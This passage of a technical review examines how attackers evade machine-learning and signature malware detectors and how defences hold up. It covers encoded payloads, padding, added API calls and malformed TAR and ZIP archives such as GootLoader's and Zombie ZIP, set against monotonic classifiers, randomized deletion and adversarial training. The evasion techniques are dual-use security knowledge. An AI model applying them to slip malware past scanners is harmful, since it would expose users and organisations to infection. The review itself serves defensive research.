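Encoding also explains why adding more classifiers gave so little protection. Static classifiers may count different things, but they all read the same encoded bytes, so their misses are far from independent, as in the case where three classifiers together still miss 20%.

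Ceschin and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when byte values are hard to predict, to check whether encoded data would stand out by looking random. In most cases, the highest entropy of any section was the same as in the original malware, where it was often high already. One of their encodings even lowered it in some files. Commercial packing tools, which also conceal a program's contents, backfired by making needforspeed more confident that the files were malicious. The model had apparently learned to associate packing with malware, an association that an attacker can avoid by writing a new carrier.

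Training on attack samples did not solve the problem either. Ceschin and colleagues retrained needforspeed with 594 altered programs from the previous year's contest. The retrained model detected all of their 2020 attack files, but its false alarms on standard Windows programs rose from 0.1% to 78.54%. The attack files were built to share features with standard Windows programs, so the model could catch them only by flagging those programs too. The increase might be smaller on other kinds of harmless software, which the team didn't include in this test.

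They suggest extracting embedded files and trying to guess the encoding. This would work against the simple encodings in the contest, but the five-second limit left little time for it, and attackers could switch to encodings that are harder to guess. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) reports that packed malware can still degrade the performance of compact static models that score well on benchmarks.

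The contest did not target the commercial scanners on VirusTotal, but they were affected as well. When CUJO AI uploaded ten of the original programs there, an average of 79% of the scanners flagged them. The average was 62% for the winning team's versions, and 53% for the originals when the organiser wrapped them in ordinary self-extracting archives. The organiser acknowledges that VirusTotal is an imperfect guide to how products perform on a customer's computer.

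### Limits of the contest as evidence

Only five attackers got past any detector while preserving the malware's behaviour. Ceschin and colleagues list scores totalling 242 points, of which their own team earned 150, or 62%, and the next two teams earned 47 and 44. One team's choice of methods therefore strongly influenced the results. If that team had stopped before encoding the payload, PEberus would have looked much stronger.

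It is also unclear from the contest how much the checks for slack space, overlays and duplicate sections contributed, because Quiring and colleagues didn't test PEberus without these checks or test the checks alone. Separating their effect would require running the same attack files against each version, preferably followed by new attacks designed for that version. The contest results support the claim that the combination resisted added content from these attackers, but they can't establish that closing the semantic gap was the reason.

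The defence of remembering earlier queries is hard to judge for the same reason. The winning team needed 741 queries for its 150 points, or just under five per point, so a detector would have few attempts to compare. But the team's carriers closely resembled one another, and Ceschin and colleagues think a detector could exploit this by linking a new carrier to one it has already caught. An attacker would then have to avoid detection on every attempt.

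CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that six submitted defences qualified in the following year's competition and that attackers evaded the best ones less than 0.2% of the time, across almost 90,000 submissions. This rate includes failed attempts, so it isn't comparable with the 2020 scores, which count the programs that finally got through. No attacker achieved a perfect score, which is progress, but the top contestants still got between 25 and 32 malicious programs past every model. A low evasion rate per submission offers little protection if an attacker can keep submitting.

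### Dynamic analysis as a remedy

Quiring and colleagues propose dynamic analysis for attacks such as the encoded payload. They had left it out of PEberus because of the five-second limit. The idea is sound in principle, because a carrier has to decode the malware before running it, and a detector that monitors execution can record the malware's behaviour.

Practical results are less impressive. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that applies fixed rules first, then MalConv and the EMBER decision trees, and finally a neural network that reads a record of the program's behaviour. The detector gets this record by running the program in an emulator, software that imitates Windows. A file reaches the emulator only if no earlier stage has flagged it.

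Adding the emulator raised detection from 88% to 89% and false alarms from 5.8% to 6.4% on 17,500 malicious and 10,000 harmless files. When used alone, the emulator failed on 45% of these files. SLIFER treats files it fails to emulate as harmless, because counting them as malware would raise its false alarms to 26%. Because harmless files have to pass through every stage, they took 6.3 seconds each on average, which would have been too slow for the contest.

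The emulator helped more against attacks. Ponte and colleagues added sections from harmless programs to malware until 388 files evaded the EMBER trees. SLIFER detected 86% of these files with the emulator and 76% without it. But the attack left the original malware readable, so this experiment doesn't measure how well emulation works against an encoded payload.

Attackers can also target the behavioural detector. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on two neural networks that classify a program by the sequence of Windows functions it calls in a sandbox. Removing calls could break the malware, so the attack only adds calls that the program doesn't need. These calls are the behavioural counterpart of padding and appear in the detector's record.

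A program may behave differently each time it runs, so a sequence that evades the detector in one run may fail in the next. Digregorio and colleagues therefore used several recorded runs to plan their changes, then ran the altered programs again. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the attack succeeded in up to 99% of runs, but that figure comes from 73 runs under the most favourable restrictions. Under the loosest restrictions, the rate was 57% or 65%, depending on the strategy.

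Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded a second detector that the attack had not been designed for. This detector was set to flag between 10% and 32.5% of harmless programs, because at the recommended 0.1% it couldn't reliably recognise even the original malware. That makes it a poor stand-in for a commercial product. The altered malware demonstrably kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. The true figure may be higher, since some differences could be normal variation between runs.

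Dynamic analysis thus removes the advantage that encoding gave the contest's winners, but it takes much longer. The sandbox in *Tarallo* allowed each program up to 300 seconds, 60 times the contest's limit. Dynamic analysis also introduces a new kind of ignored content, calls that serve no purpose. Digregorio and colleagues plan to look for ways to delete these calls before classification. Like stripping unused bytes from a file, this requires knowing which parts the program needs.

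### Fixed rules in front of a learned model

SLIFER's fixed rules contributed more against the attack than its emulator did. Without the rules, detection of the altered files fell from 86% to 71%. The rules are written in YARA, a language for describing byte patterns found in known malware. Some of the harmless sections that the attack added happened to contain such patterns, so they triggered rules that the original malware had not.

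Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, examined how such a layer affects the model behind it. They collected about 2,700 public rules and trained models only on files that neither the rules nor a list of known Windows programs had already classified. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the combined systems matched or slightly outperformed models trained on all the data. They also tended to be more robust to added content.

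Part of the reason is that adding content can't erase a pattern already present in the malware. The attack also created new matches that its designers could hardly have foreseen. One rule contained an exception to avoid flagging a harmless telemetry program. When the attack copied only fragments of that program, the exception didn't apply and the rule fired.

The rules flagged 0.96% of harmless files in one test set and 0.89% in a later one, and adjusting the learned model cannot lower these rates. The contest's 1% limit would have left the model only 0.04 or 0.11 percentage points for additional false alarms. Ponte and colleagues used the public rules without first removing those that often misfire, so better rules would help. They tested only attacks that add content, whereas encoding a payload also removes the patterns that rules match. A rule would then have to match the carrier or its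 decoding routine.

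## Detectors designed to tolerate added content

A detector can clean a file safely only if it can identify which bytes the program needs. The alternative is to leave the suspect bytes in and use a classifier that an attacker cannot evade by adding content, or can evade only by adding more than a proven limit.

### Monotonic classification

A malware classifier f is monotonic if raising a feature's value never lowers the malware score. That is, if x and x′ are two lists of feature values and xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). An attacker who can only raise feature values therefore can't make a detected program look harmless.

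Suppose a detector counts a program's suspicious imports, s, and its ordinary text strings, t, and flags the program if its score is above 5. A standard classifier might use the score 3s − 0.5t, because harmless programs tend to contain more text. A monotonic classifier's score can't fall when either count rises, so it might use 3s.

| Program | s | t | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
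| Malware | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| The same malware with ten strings added | 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Harmless program | 4 | 40 | −8 | 12 |

Ten added strings are enough to evade the ordinary classifier, but adding strings never evades the monotonic one. However, the monotonic classifier also flags the harmless program. That program has at least as much of every feature as the malware, so any monotonic classifier must give it at least as high a score, and any threshold that catches the malware will also flag it.

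*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports this kind of overlap for 32% of Android malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses every feature in the app. More detailed features therefore reduce the accuracy lost by making a classifier monotonic.

### Features that an attacker can only increase

The guarantee also requires features that added content can't reduce, such as counts. Relative frequencies, like those in EMBER's byte histograms, don't qualify because they always sum to 100%, so padding that raises one must lower another.

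Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, trained a monotonic neural network on EMBER features and tested evasion attacks on 200 malicious programs that it detected. Only 71.5% of the programs were still detected whichever attack was used, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. The monotonic constraint offers no guarantee for features that an attacker can lower, and in this test it reduced robustness.

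In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) chose features by asking how easily an attacker could change each of the 13 feature categories in an earlier detector. They kept eight. They dropped network addresses, for example, because attackers can switch servers, and short sequences of Windows function calls, because inserting an extra call breaks up a sequence.

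Some features needed rewriting first:

- They replaced each count with yes-or-no features for powers of two, such as "opened at least 32 files". Opening more files can switch these on but never off.
- They reversed the digital signature feature, so that it is 1 when a trusted publisher has not signed the program. An attacker can remove a signature but can't easily obtain one.
- They merged imports listed in the file with functions that the program loads at run time, because an attacker can easily swap one for the other.

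The same idea works for records of a program's behaviour. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), from the security company Kaspersky Lab, proposes features and classifiers for which new lines in an execution log can only raise the malware score. This would counter attacks that add useless function calls, like the one in *Tarallo*, if the features don't depend on which calls are adjacent.

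A Microsoft blog post explains that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model. Incer and colleagues argue that removing an import is not trivial because the malware usually needs it. The carriers in the 2020 contest show a way around this, since a static detector can extract the carrier's imports but not those of the encoded program inside. Incer and colleagues also used features from a sandbox, which could reveal the hidden program once it runs.

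### The cost in detection

Incer and colleagues trained on VirusTotal data from 2011 to 2014 and tested on files scanned after the training period. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. Part of the difference comes from features that the monotonic classifier dropped and the ordinary classifier used, so the experiment doesn't show how much the monotonic constraint alone lowers detection.

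They recovered most of the loss by flagging a file if either classifier did. One such pair detected 73% of malware with 1.1% false alarms. The monotonic classifier accounted for 56 of those 73 points, and attackers can't evade those detections by adding features. The other 17 points depend on the ordinary classifier and could be lost under attack. PEberus also included a monotonic classifier.

For security, a detector only has to keep flagging malware after additions. Whether additions raise a harmless file's score doesn't matter, so full monotonicity isn't strictly required. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) calls the monotonic property very strong for this reason, and proposes a narrower guarantee that covers only insertions into malicious PDFs.

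Herzog and colleagues keep the full property but change the classifier. Their detector, MalSets, uses a text encoder to turn each feature's name into numbers, so it can use features that never appeared in training. A small network computes 200 responses to each feature, and the detector keeps the strongest response of each kind, as MalConv does. Unlike MalConv, it gives no response a negative weight, so adding features can't lower the score.

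They trained the detectors on Google Play apps from 2021, updated them every month, and reported results from July 2022 to December 2024. They measured F1, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. MalSets scored 38.4%, against 48.1% for the same design without the constraint, a relative loss of 20%. Monotonic decision trees of the kind that Incer and colleagues used scored 23.9%, against 38.1% for ordinary trees, a relative loss of 37%. The constraint still reduces F1 substantially, but MalSets beat ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison.

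None of five attacks evaded a monotonic detector. The strongest, which had full knowledge of the model, evaded all but one of the other existing detectors at least 95.7% of the time. The monotonic detectors were certain to resist these attacks, which only added features. Herzog and colleagues treat removal and obfuscation as out of scope, although both are feasible.

### Voting on randomly thinned copies

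A different kind of guarantee covers deletions and substitutions as well as insertions, but only up to a limited number of bytes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with probability p. At p = 99.5%, a program of 200,000 bytes shrinks to about 1,000, still in their original order. A classifier labels every copy, and the file gets the majority label. Huang and colleagues trained the classifier, MalConv, on files with bytes deleted, because classifiers trained normally do poorly on such short fragments.

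Suppose an attacker inserts r bytes. With probability pʳ, random deletion removes all of them, and the result is a copy that the original file could have produced too. The inserted bytes can therefore affect at most a share 1 − pʳ of the copies. Much the same argument covers deleted and substituted bytes. If the classifier labels a share μ of the original file's copies malicious, it must label at least μ − (1 − pʳ) of the altered file's copies malicious. The file stays detected while this is at least one half:

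μ − 1 + pʳ ≥ 1/2, which gives r ≤ log(3/2 − μ) / log p.

With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.9, the guarantee covers up to 101 changed bytes. With μ = 1, it covers up to 138, the maximum for this value of p. The detector estimates μ from a sample of about a thousand copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

On Sleipnir2, a Windows malware dataset, MalConv labelled 98.9% of files correctly without this defence and 96.5% with it, at p = 99.5%. For 91% of test files, the defended detector's label was correct and provably would not change under up to 128 byte edits (the certified accuracy at 128 bytes). The median guarantee covered 137 byte edits, or about 0.06% of the file's size.

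That median is almost the maximum of 138, so a better classifier could hardly improve it. Deleting 99.9% of bytes raises the median to 688, but accuracy falls to 83.7%. Huang and colleagues also lowered the share of votes needed to flag a file, which extended the median guarantee for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. By the formula, a 582-byte guarantee requires flagging a file when only about 5% of its copies look malicious. The trade-off was worse on their second dataset, VTFeed, where a median guarantee of 68 bytes reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points.

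These limits are small compared with real attacks. Suciu and colleagues appended 10,000 bytes, about 73 times the median guarantee, and changed about 1,000 bytes in their slack attack. The Extend and Shift attacks altered roughly 2,000 bytes on the deeper networks. GoFlateLoader's overlay is hundreds of megabytes long. Gimenez and colleagues consider any limit on the size of a change unrealistic for malware, because nobody looks at a program's bytes and a large change takes the attacker little effort.

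Huang and colleagues use YARA rules to defend the size of the edits their guarantee covers. In a sample of programs, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches with one widely used rule set, so an attacker could escape most of those rules with an edit that the guarantee covers. This shows that small edits matter, but an attacker can still make larger ones.

The method can still help beyond its guarantee. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them went well past the certified distance. The thinned detector had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six. It cut the success rate of Disp, which moves pieces of code to another part of the program, by 20 percentage points. Huang and colleagues knew of no earlier defence against Disp. Outside the certified distance, these are only test results, which a new attack could overturn.

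### Learning what attackers can change

Monotonic classification needs an expert to decide which features an attacker can lower. ERDALT, a framework from Gimenez and colleagues, learns this from examples of attacks. It uses a preprocessing function to combine the extracted features, then applies a monotonic classifier.

The example given for ERDALT is a program that can open files with either of two equivalent Windows functions, A and B. If the attacker replaces one call to A with a call to B, the count of A falls by 1 and the count of B rises by 1. The count of A is therefore unsafe for a monotonic classifier, but the sum of both counts doesn't change. ERDALT represents the attack as a list of differences, (−1, +1), and allows only feature combinations that no such attack lowers. It allows A + B because the sum changes by 0, and rejects A alone because its count changes by −1.

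The combinations are linear, so the effects of successive changes add up. If no single change can lower a combination, no sequence of changes can either, so the monotonic classifier's score cannot fall. The proof assumes that each kind of change has the same effect on the features of every program, and that training covers all of these effects. EMBER's histograms don't fit the first assumption, because the same appended text shifts the byte shares of a small program much more than those of a large one. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust rather than certified.

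They also prove that every robust detector can be split into a preprocessing function and a monotonic one. This is less useful than it sounds, because the preprocessing function could be the robust detector itself, whose output an attacker can only change from harmless to harmful. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a robust detector.

They trained each defence with 1,033 attack samples, then ran eight attacks on 200 detected malicious programs. The table gives the area under the curve for unaltered files and the share of the 200 programs that the detector still caught under all eight attacks.

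| Detector using EMBER features | Area under the curve | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Learned combinations, ordinary network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest, unsafe features removed | 95.2% | 100% |

ERDALT improves on the ordinary network in both columns, but a simpler method does better still. Gimenez and colleagues removed every feature that an attack sample had lowered and trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on the rest. On this evidence, the case for ERDALT's more complicated design is weak.

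The attacks came from a toolkit by Demetrio and colleagues, had access only to the detector's output and were limited to 60 seconds each. ERDALT is most vulnerable to changes missing from the training samples, and no attack was designed to find one.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also learns from attack samples, but it does not constrain the classifier. Keane Lucas and colleagues applied it to malware classifiers that read raw bytes. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) report in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* that this cut attack success from 90% to 5% in controlled settings, and that training typically takes 8 to 12 times as long. They mention no adaptive attack in their summary, so an attacker using other kinds of changes might succeed more than 5% of the time.

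*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much a new attack matters. The researchers attacked a random forest that used EMBER features instead of raw bytes. Their tool, MAB-malware, tries combinations of changes such as added sections and rewritten code. They retrained the detector on the successful samples, then attacked it again. In a further experiment, they repeated this cycle until the tool found no new samples. The table shows evasion rates for three families of malware.

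| Family | No retraining | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of retraining barely improved detection of DCRat, because the attack tool found other changes that worked. Testing the retrained detector only on old attack samples would have hidden this.

The results for repeated rounds look excellent but rest on few files. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malicious programs per family, and with no evasions in 50 attempts, the true evasion rate could still be around 6%. The attack was adaptive in that it ran against the final detector, but it used the same list of changes as in training. Ceschin and colleagues' experience with needforspeed suggests that false alarms could also increase. Jurečková and colleagues saw no such increase, though each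 family's dataset had only 250 harmless files, split between training, validation and testing.

### Reducing the precision of features

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi propose a defence that needs less computation, which rounds feature values so that small alterations disappear. It keeps 8 bits of precision when the classifier is confident, 6 when it is less confident and 4 when it is very uncertain. On a scale of 0 to 255, 4 bits means rounding to multiples of 16. The values 100 and 103 both become 96, so a change from one to the other has no effect. But 105 becomes 112, so an attacker can turn a small change into a large one when a value is close to a rounding boundary.

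The detector measures uncertainty by running the classifier ten times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. If they vary too much, it also runs a second classifier that uses supposedly more reliable features. Those features include byte histograms, which padding easily changes.

On EMBER data, the defence reduced average attack success from 72.3% to 34.4%, and accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 91.0%. It took 1.76 times as much computation as the undefended model. In the same comparison, adversarial training reduced average attack success to 28.6%, at ten times the computation.

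Chaudhary and Doppalpudi tried an adaptive attack, which estimates gradients through the rounding step and averages over the random runs. It succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for an ordinary gradient attack. An attacker who knows more about the defence should do at least as well as one who knows less, so the adaptive attack was probably too weak, perhaps partly because it was limited to 50 queries.

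Their theoretical argument has a similar weakness because it assumes that uncertainty grows with the size of the attacker's change. An adaptive attacker would look for changes that leave the classifier confidently wrong, and the defence would then keep full precision and never use the second classifier.

### The harmful content must reach the model

All of these defences depend on the output of preprocessing and feature extraction. Herzog and colleagues write the condition for monotonic detectors as E(z) ⊆ E(T(z)), where E(z) is the set of features extracted from an app z and T(z) is the app after the attack. Every original feature must therefore still be present after the attack. Adding content to a file doesn't ensure this, because the addition may cause a parser to stop early or skip a section, and features then disappear although nothing was removed from the program.

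A monotonic detector handles missing features especially badly because, if all feature values are zero or more, an input with no features gets the lowest possible score. In the example with suspicious imports, the malware's score drops from 12 to 0 if the parser fails to find the import table.

RS-Del's guarantee is measured in changes to the bytes that reach the classifier. If an attacker alters one length field and preprocessing then drops 100,000 bytes, the classifier's input is 100,000 deletions away from the original, far outside any certified distance. Reading raw bytes avoids some parsing errors, but MalConv still reads only the first 2 MB, and the compressed contents of an archive look nothing like the program inside. ERDALT and adversarial training could include failed extractions among their attack samples, but this can't help when harmless files also reach the classifier empty.

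A detector can treat a parsing error as a feature that raises the score, which fits a monotonic design well. This only works when the parser detects the error. If it reads the wrong part of a file without raising an error, the classifier receives plausible features that give no sign of the mistake.

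## Archives and file types that scanners misread

A scanner must identify a file's type and then unpack or parse the file before it can examine the contents. If either step goes wrong, the harmful part may never reach the classifier, and the attacker has no need to disguise it. In 2012, Jana and Shmatikov found 45 such exploits and tested them on 36 popular antivirus scanners, all of which were vulnerable.

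The five test viruses were simple and well known, and included EICAR, a harmless file made only for testing scanners. The exploits altered only metadata, the parts of a file that describe its type and layout, and left the virus intact. An exploit counted as successful if a scanner recognised the virus in the original file but not in the altered one, and at least one application still processed the altered file correctly.

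### Mistaking one file type for another

A file's type determines how a scanner parses it and which checks the scanner runs. Scanners identify the type by looking for byte sequences characteristic of a format, usually at a fixed position. They don't rely on the file extension, because users can open any file with any program. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, compared the start of each file with a list of these byte sequences and stopped at the first match.

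A file can contain the markers of two formats at once. A TAR archive begins with the name of the first file inside it, so its opening bytes can be almost anything. Jana and Shmatikov found 12 pairs of file types that an attacker could make ClamAV confuse. A scanner that mistakes an archive for a picture doesn't unpack it. ClamAV also skipped some file types, such as MPEG video, because no major virus affected them.

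One remedy is to process a file as every type it matches. The scanner then needs a limit on the number of types, or an attacker could overload it with a file full of markers. It also needs an unpacker for each type, but when Jana and Shmatikov checked 11 archive formats, most of them less common, no scanner supported more than six.

### Comparing scanners with applications

Errors in parsing can occur even when the scanner has the right type. To find them, Jana and Shmatikov wrote a tool that compares scanners with applications automatically. It starts with a clean file and an infected file in the same format:

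1. It makes a small change to one field in the clean file's header.
2. It opens the clean file in the real application to check that the application still accepts it.
3. If so, it makes the same change to the infected file and submits that to the scanners.

If a scanner no longer recognises a virus after a field is changed, its parser and the application's probably disagree about that field. Testing the change on a clean file first is faster, because researchers then need an isolated machine only for the final check that the malware still unpacks or loads.

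The tool found dozens of parsing errors in 21 scanners, although it covered only three formats and changed one field at a time. It couldn't find exploits that require several consistent changes, so Jana and Shmatikov found those by hand. The table shows some of the results.

| Altered file | What the application did | Scanners that missed the virus (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| TAR archive with a wrong length for its first file | Found and extracted the infected second file | 35 |
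| TAR archive with a stated length far beyond its end | Extracted the virus with a warning | 29 |
| Gzip archive with the virus split between two compressed streams | Joined the two parts | 20 |
| TAR archive followed by an infected ZIP archive | Extracted the virus if the user opened the file as a ZIP | 20 |
| Infected ZIP archive with random bytes in front | Skipped the random bytes | 12 |
| Infected Linux program with the wrong byte order in its header | Loaded it as usual | 12 |

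The first exploit worked because most scanners ignored checksums. Each file in a TAR archive has a header with the file's length and a checksum, a number that reveals errors in the header. Ignoring checksums seems the safer choice because a damaged archive can still contain malware. In the exploit, the first header had a wrong length and a wrong checksum. The standard program on Linux detected the wrong checksum, skipped that header and searched for the next one. Most scanners used the wrong length, so they looked for the second header in the wrong place and missed the infected file.

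In the last exploit, a field that the application ignores presumably misled the scanners. Linux did not check the byte-order field in the header before loading a program, but a scanner that relies on this field will misread the other numbers in the header if the field is wrong. A single ignored byte can make a detector miss content that the application uses, which is much worse than the small shift in score that an appended byte usually causes.

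Jana and Shmatikov write that some exploits evaded all 36 scanners, but the highest count in their results is 35. They also tried a few exploits on Gmail without knowing which scanner it used, and three got through.

### Why a learned classifier inherits the fault

The scanners in the study relied largely on signatures, patterns taken from known malware. Jana and Shmatikov did not separately test learned classifiers, but their argument applies to them too, because any detector that works from a file's contents must first find those contents. If the parser stops before the second file in an archive, p(x) is the same whether that file is a virus or a photo. A learned classifier may recognise new malware that has no signature, but only if the malware is in its input.

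Misidentifying a file's type can do similar damage. A detector may have one model for Windows programs and another for scripts, so a misidentified file goes to a model that wasn't trained on files of its kind.

A monotonic detector can count parsing errors as a sign of malware. This would catch some of the exploits, but many harmless files are malformed too. An earlier study that Jana and Shmatikov cite found structural anomalies in up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation, so blocking every file that departs from its specification would cause far too many false alarms.

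### Reproducing every application's reading

Jana and Shmatikov explain why it is so difficult to solve this by writing a better parser. Applications are supposed to open damaged and slightly incorrect files, since users would complain otherwise. Specifications usually don't cover these files, so each application handles them in its own way. A scanner on a mail server protects many computers and doesn't know which application will open an attachment, so it has to allow for every application's behaviour.

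They express this as a formula. For a given format, let C be the set of inputs that comply with the specification, and S(x) the specified reading of x. There are n applications. Let Nᵢ be the set of non-compliant inputs that application i accepts anyway, and Rᵢ(x) its own reading of such an input. The scanner must then produce:

AV(x) = S(x) if x is in C

AV(x) = R₁(x) ∪ R₂(x) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(x) if x is in at least one of N₁, …, Nₙ

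AV(x) = error otherwise

The scanner reads a compliant file as the specification prescribes. For any other file, it collects the readings of all the applications that accept it, and it may reject the file only if no application accepts it.

Suppose the specification for the invented format from the first section requires n to be at least 1. A file with n = 0 is then non-compliant, but both versions of the application accept it. The older version reads no content and the newer one reads 9, 9, 8, 10. The scanner must examine both readings and flag the file because the second is harmful. Flagging the file avoids the need for a single output that suits both versions, which doesn't exist, but it causes a false alarm for everyone who has the older version.

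The first line of the formula is optimistic because, as Jana and Shmatikov themselves point out, many specifications are incomplete, so applications can differ even on compliant files. For example, a file made of a TAR archive followed by a ZIP archive can validly be read as either, depending on which program opens it. The union would have to cover these files as well.

The number of readings grows quickly. If a file matches three formats, and each format has four applications with two versions each, the scanner may need 24 readings. Most will be identical, but if all 24 differed and each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, up to 2.4% of harmless files would trigger one.

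A scanner cannot easily reproduce the behaviour of even one application, because it must copy the bugs too. Of 743 compatibility bugs between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 concerned file processing, although OpenOffice's developers had worked for years to match Microsoft's formats. Jana and Shmatikov tried three Linux programs on the TAR archive whose stated length was too large. GNU tar extracted the file with a warning, but 7-Zip could not extract it. File Roller, a graphical interface that runs GNU tar, also failed because it treated GNU tar's warning code as an error.

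Applications also change from one version to the next, and Windows versions even differ in how they load programs. When an application's parser changes, someone has to rewrite the scanner's code, while a new virus signature only needs a database entry.

A normaliser must still parse a malformed archive before rewriting it in standard form, so it has to find where each file begins and tolerate the same errors as the application. If it gets this wrong, the classifier receives a rewritten archive without the malware and the user opens the original, unless the defender delivers the rewritten version instead.

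### Letting the real application do the parsing

A scanner can avoid writing its own parser by opening the file in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs the real operating system and application. It then watches from outside for signs of malware. According to Jana and Shmatikov, this defeats their exploits only if four conditions hold:

- The operating system and applications in the virtual machine are exact replicas of those on the protected computer.
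- If the protected computers differ, the scanner replicates every configuration.
- The virtual machine reproduces what a person would do, including answers to questions such as whether to repair a damaged file.
- Malware cannot evade analysis by detecting the virtual machine and behaving differently there.

The question about repairs comes from an exploit in which they damaged the beginning of an infected RAR archive. The RAR program offered to repair the archive and then extracted the virus. They report that no scanner detected the attack, although their list of affected scanners has 33 entries. A virtual machine that always declines the repair would miss the virus too.

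A company that gives all its employees the same software can come close to meeting the first two conditions, but a public mail service cannot, because it has no list of the programs its users run. Jana and Shmatikov consider it hard to meet all four conditions in a working product.

Archives are easier for a scanner on the user's computer, because it can check the files after the user extracts them. This doesn't work for formats that the application parses only in memory. In one experiment, ClamAV caught a virus when it was extracted from a malformed archive, but missed an infected Word document with a malformed list of macros, even when OpenOffice opened it. Sharing the application's parser would help. ClamAV already did this for gzip files, and the exploit with two compressed streams failed against it.

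### ZIP parsers since the 2012 study

Most of the errors from 2012 were probably easy to fix, but new ones keep appearing. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used automated comparison to search for disagreements between ZIP parsers. Office documents, Android apps and Java programs are also ZIP archives, so these disagreements affect much more than ordinary downloads. Gmail, Coremail and Zoho paid rewards for the findings, and three other software projects, including LibreOffice, issued official vulnerability entries.

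Another 2025 entry, SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-8291*, explains that Python's built-in ZIP library read some archives differently from other tools, which also exposed security scanners built on it. Alpha-Omega (2025) attributes part of the problem with archives to backward compatibility, since developers keep supporting old features and bugs for a long time. Scanner developers therefore have to keep handling those features and bugs too.

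### GootLoader's malformed archives

Criminals also use archives that only some programs can open. GootLoader, which reappeared in November 2025 after a break, is malware that gains access to computers and passes it on to other criminals, including ransomware groups. *Planned failure* (Walton, 2026), a report for the security company Expel, describes how GootLoader reaches victims as a script inside a deliberately malformed ZIP archive. The tool built into Windows opens the archive reliably, but many others, including 7-Zip and WinRAR, do not.

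An archive that opens in the built-in Windows tool but fails in others can reach victims while evading analysis. Many victims double-click the archive, Windows opens it, and a second double-click runs the script. Analysts and automated systems often unpack files with other tools, so their analysis fails at the first step. The attacker loses some potential victims who have replaced the Windows tool, but evidently considers that acceptable.

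The malformed archive consists of 500 to 1,000 copies of one ZIP file joined together. Its closing record is incomplete, and its two descriptions of the enclosed file contradict each other. In the sample Walton examined, 803 copies took up 76.1 MB, although the script needs only about 95 KB when packed normally. The extra copies add nothing to what Windows extracts. Tech Monitor reported an earlier campaign that also joined ZIP archives together to exploit differences between programs.

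Walton could not determine which irregularity stops which program. The archive therefore shows why it is hard to reproduce how an application reads a file. A developer can see that the Windows tool accepts the archive without knowing which of the tool's rules to copy. For comparison, Walton made a clean archive by unpacking the script and packing it again. This is a form of normalisation, but it was possible only after a program had opened the original.

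The browser assembles the archive on the victim's computer, so a scanner that monitors the network never receives it in its final form. The number of copies and some field values are random, so every victim gets a different file and lists of known files are useless. Even if a scanner unpacks the archive, the script is hard to classify because it usually has about 100 malicious lines hidden among 10,000 lines of harmless code.

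The same irregularities make the archive easy to recognise. Walton published a detection rule that flags archives with more than 100 repetitions of their internal records, which hardly any legitimate archive should contain. Like PEberus's check for filled slack space, the rule finds signs of tampering in content that the application ignores. It works only as long as GootLoader's developer keeps the current design, and Walton expects that publishing it may prompt a change.

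Walton also recommends that administrators set Windows to open scripts of this type in a text editor. Double-clicking a script then displays it instead of running it, regardless of the archive it came in.

### Zombie ZIP and its custom loader

In March 2026, Chris Aziz of Bombadil Systems published a different kind of malformed archive called Zombie ZIP. SC Media's *‘Zombie ZIP’ slips malware past 98% of antivirus engines* explains that the archive's header describes the contents as uncompressed when they are compressed. A scanner that relies on the header examines the bytes without decompressing them and finds no match for known malware.

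Ordinary programs can't recover the malware either. They also follow the header, so the result doesn't match the archive's checksum, and they report an error or produce corrupted output. Aziz therefore supplied a loader, a small program that ignores the header and decompresses the contents.

The published counts come from scanners on VirusTotal or similar collections of engines:

| Date | Engines that missed the file | Source |
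|---|---|---|
| Week of disclosure, from 9 March | 50 of 51 | Aziz's test, as SC Media reports |
| Six days after disclosure | 60 of 63 | Tom's Hardware |

Tom's Hardware's *Zombie ZIP vulnerability lets compressed malware leisurely stroll past 95% of antivirus* (2026) gives the later figure. Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026) repeats it and adds that the company's own products detected both the archive and the malware. The number of engines that caught the file rose from one to three, but the two tests covered different sets of engines, so the rise may not reflect any improvement.

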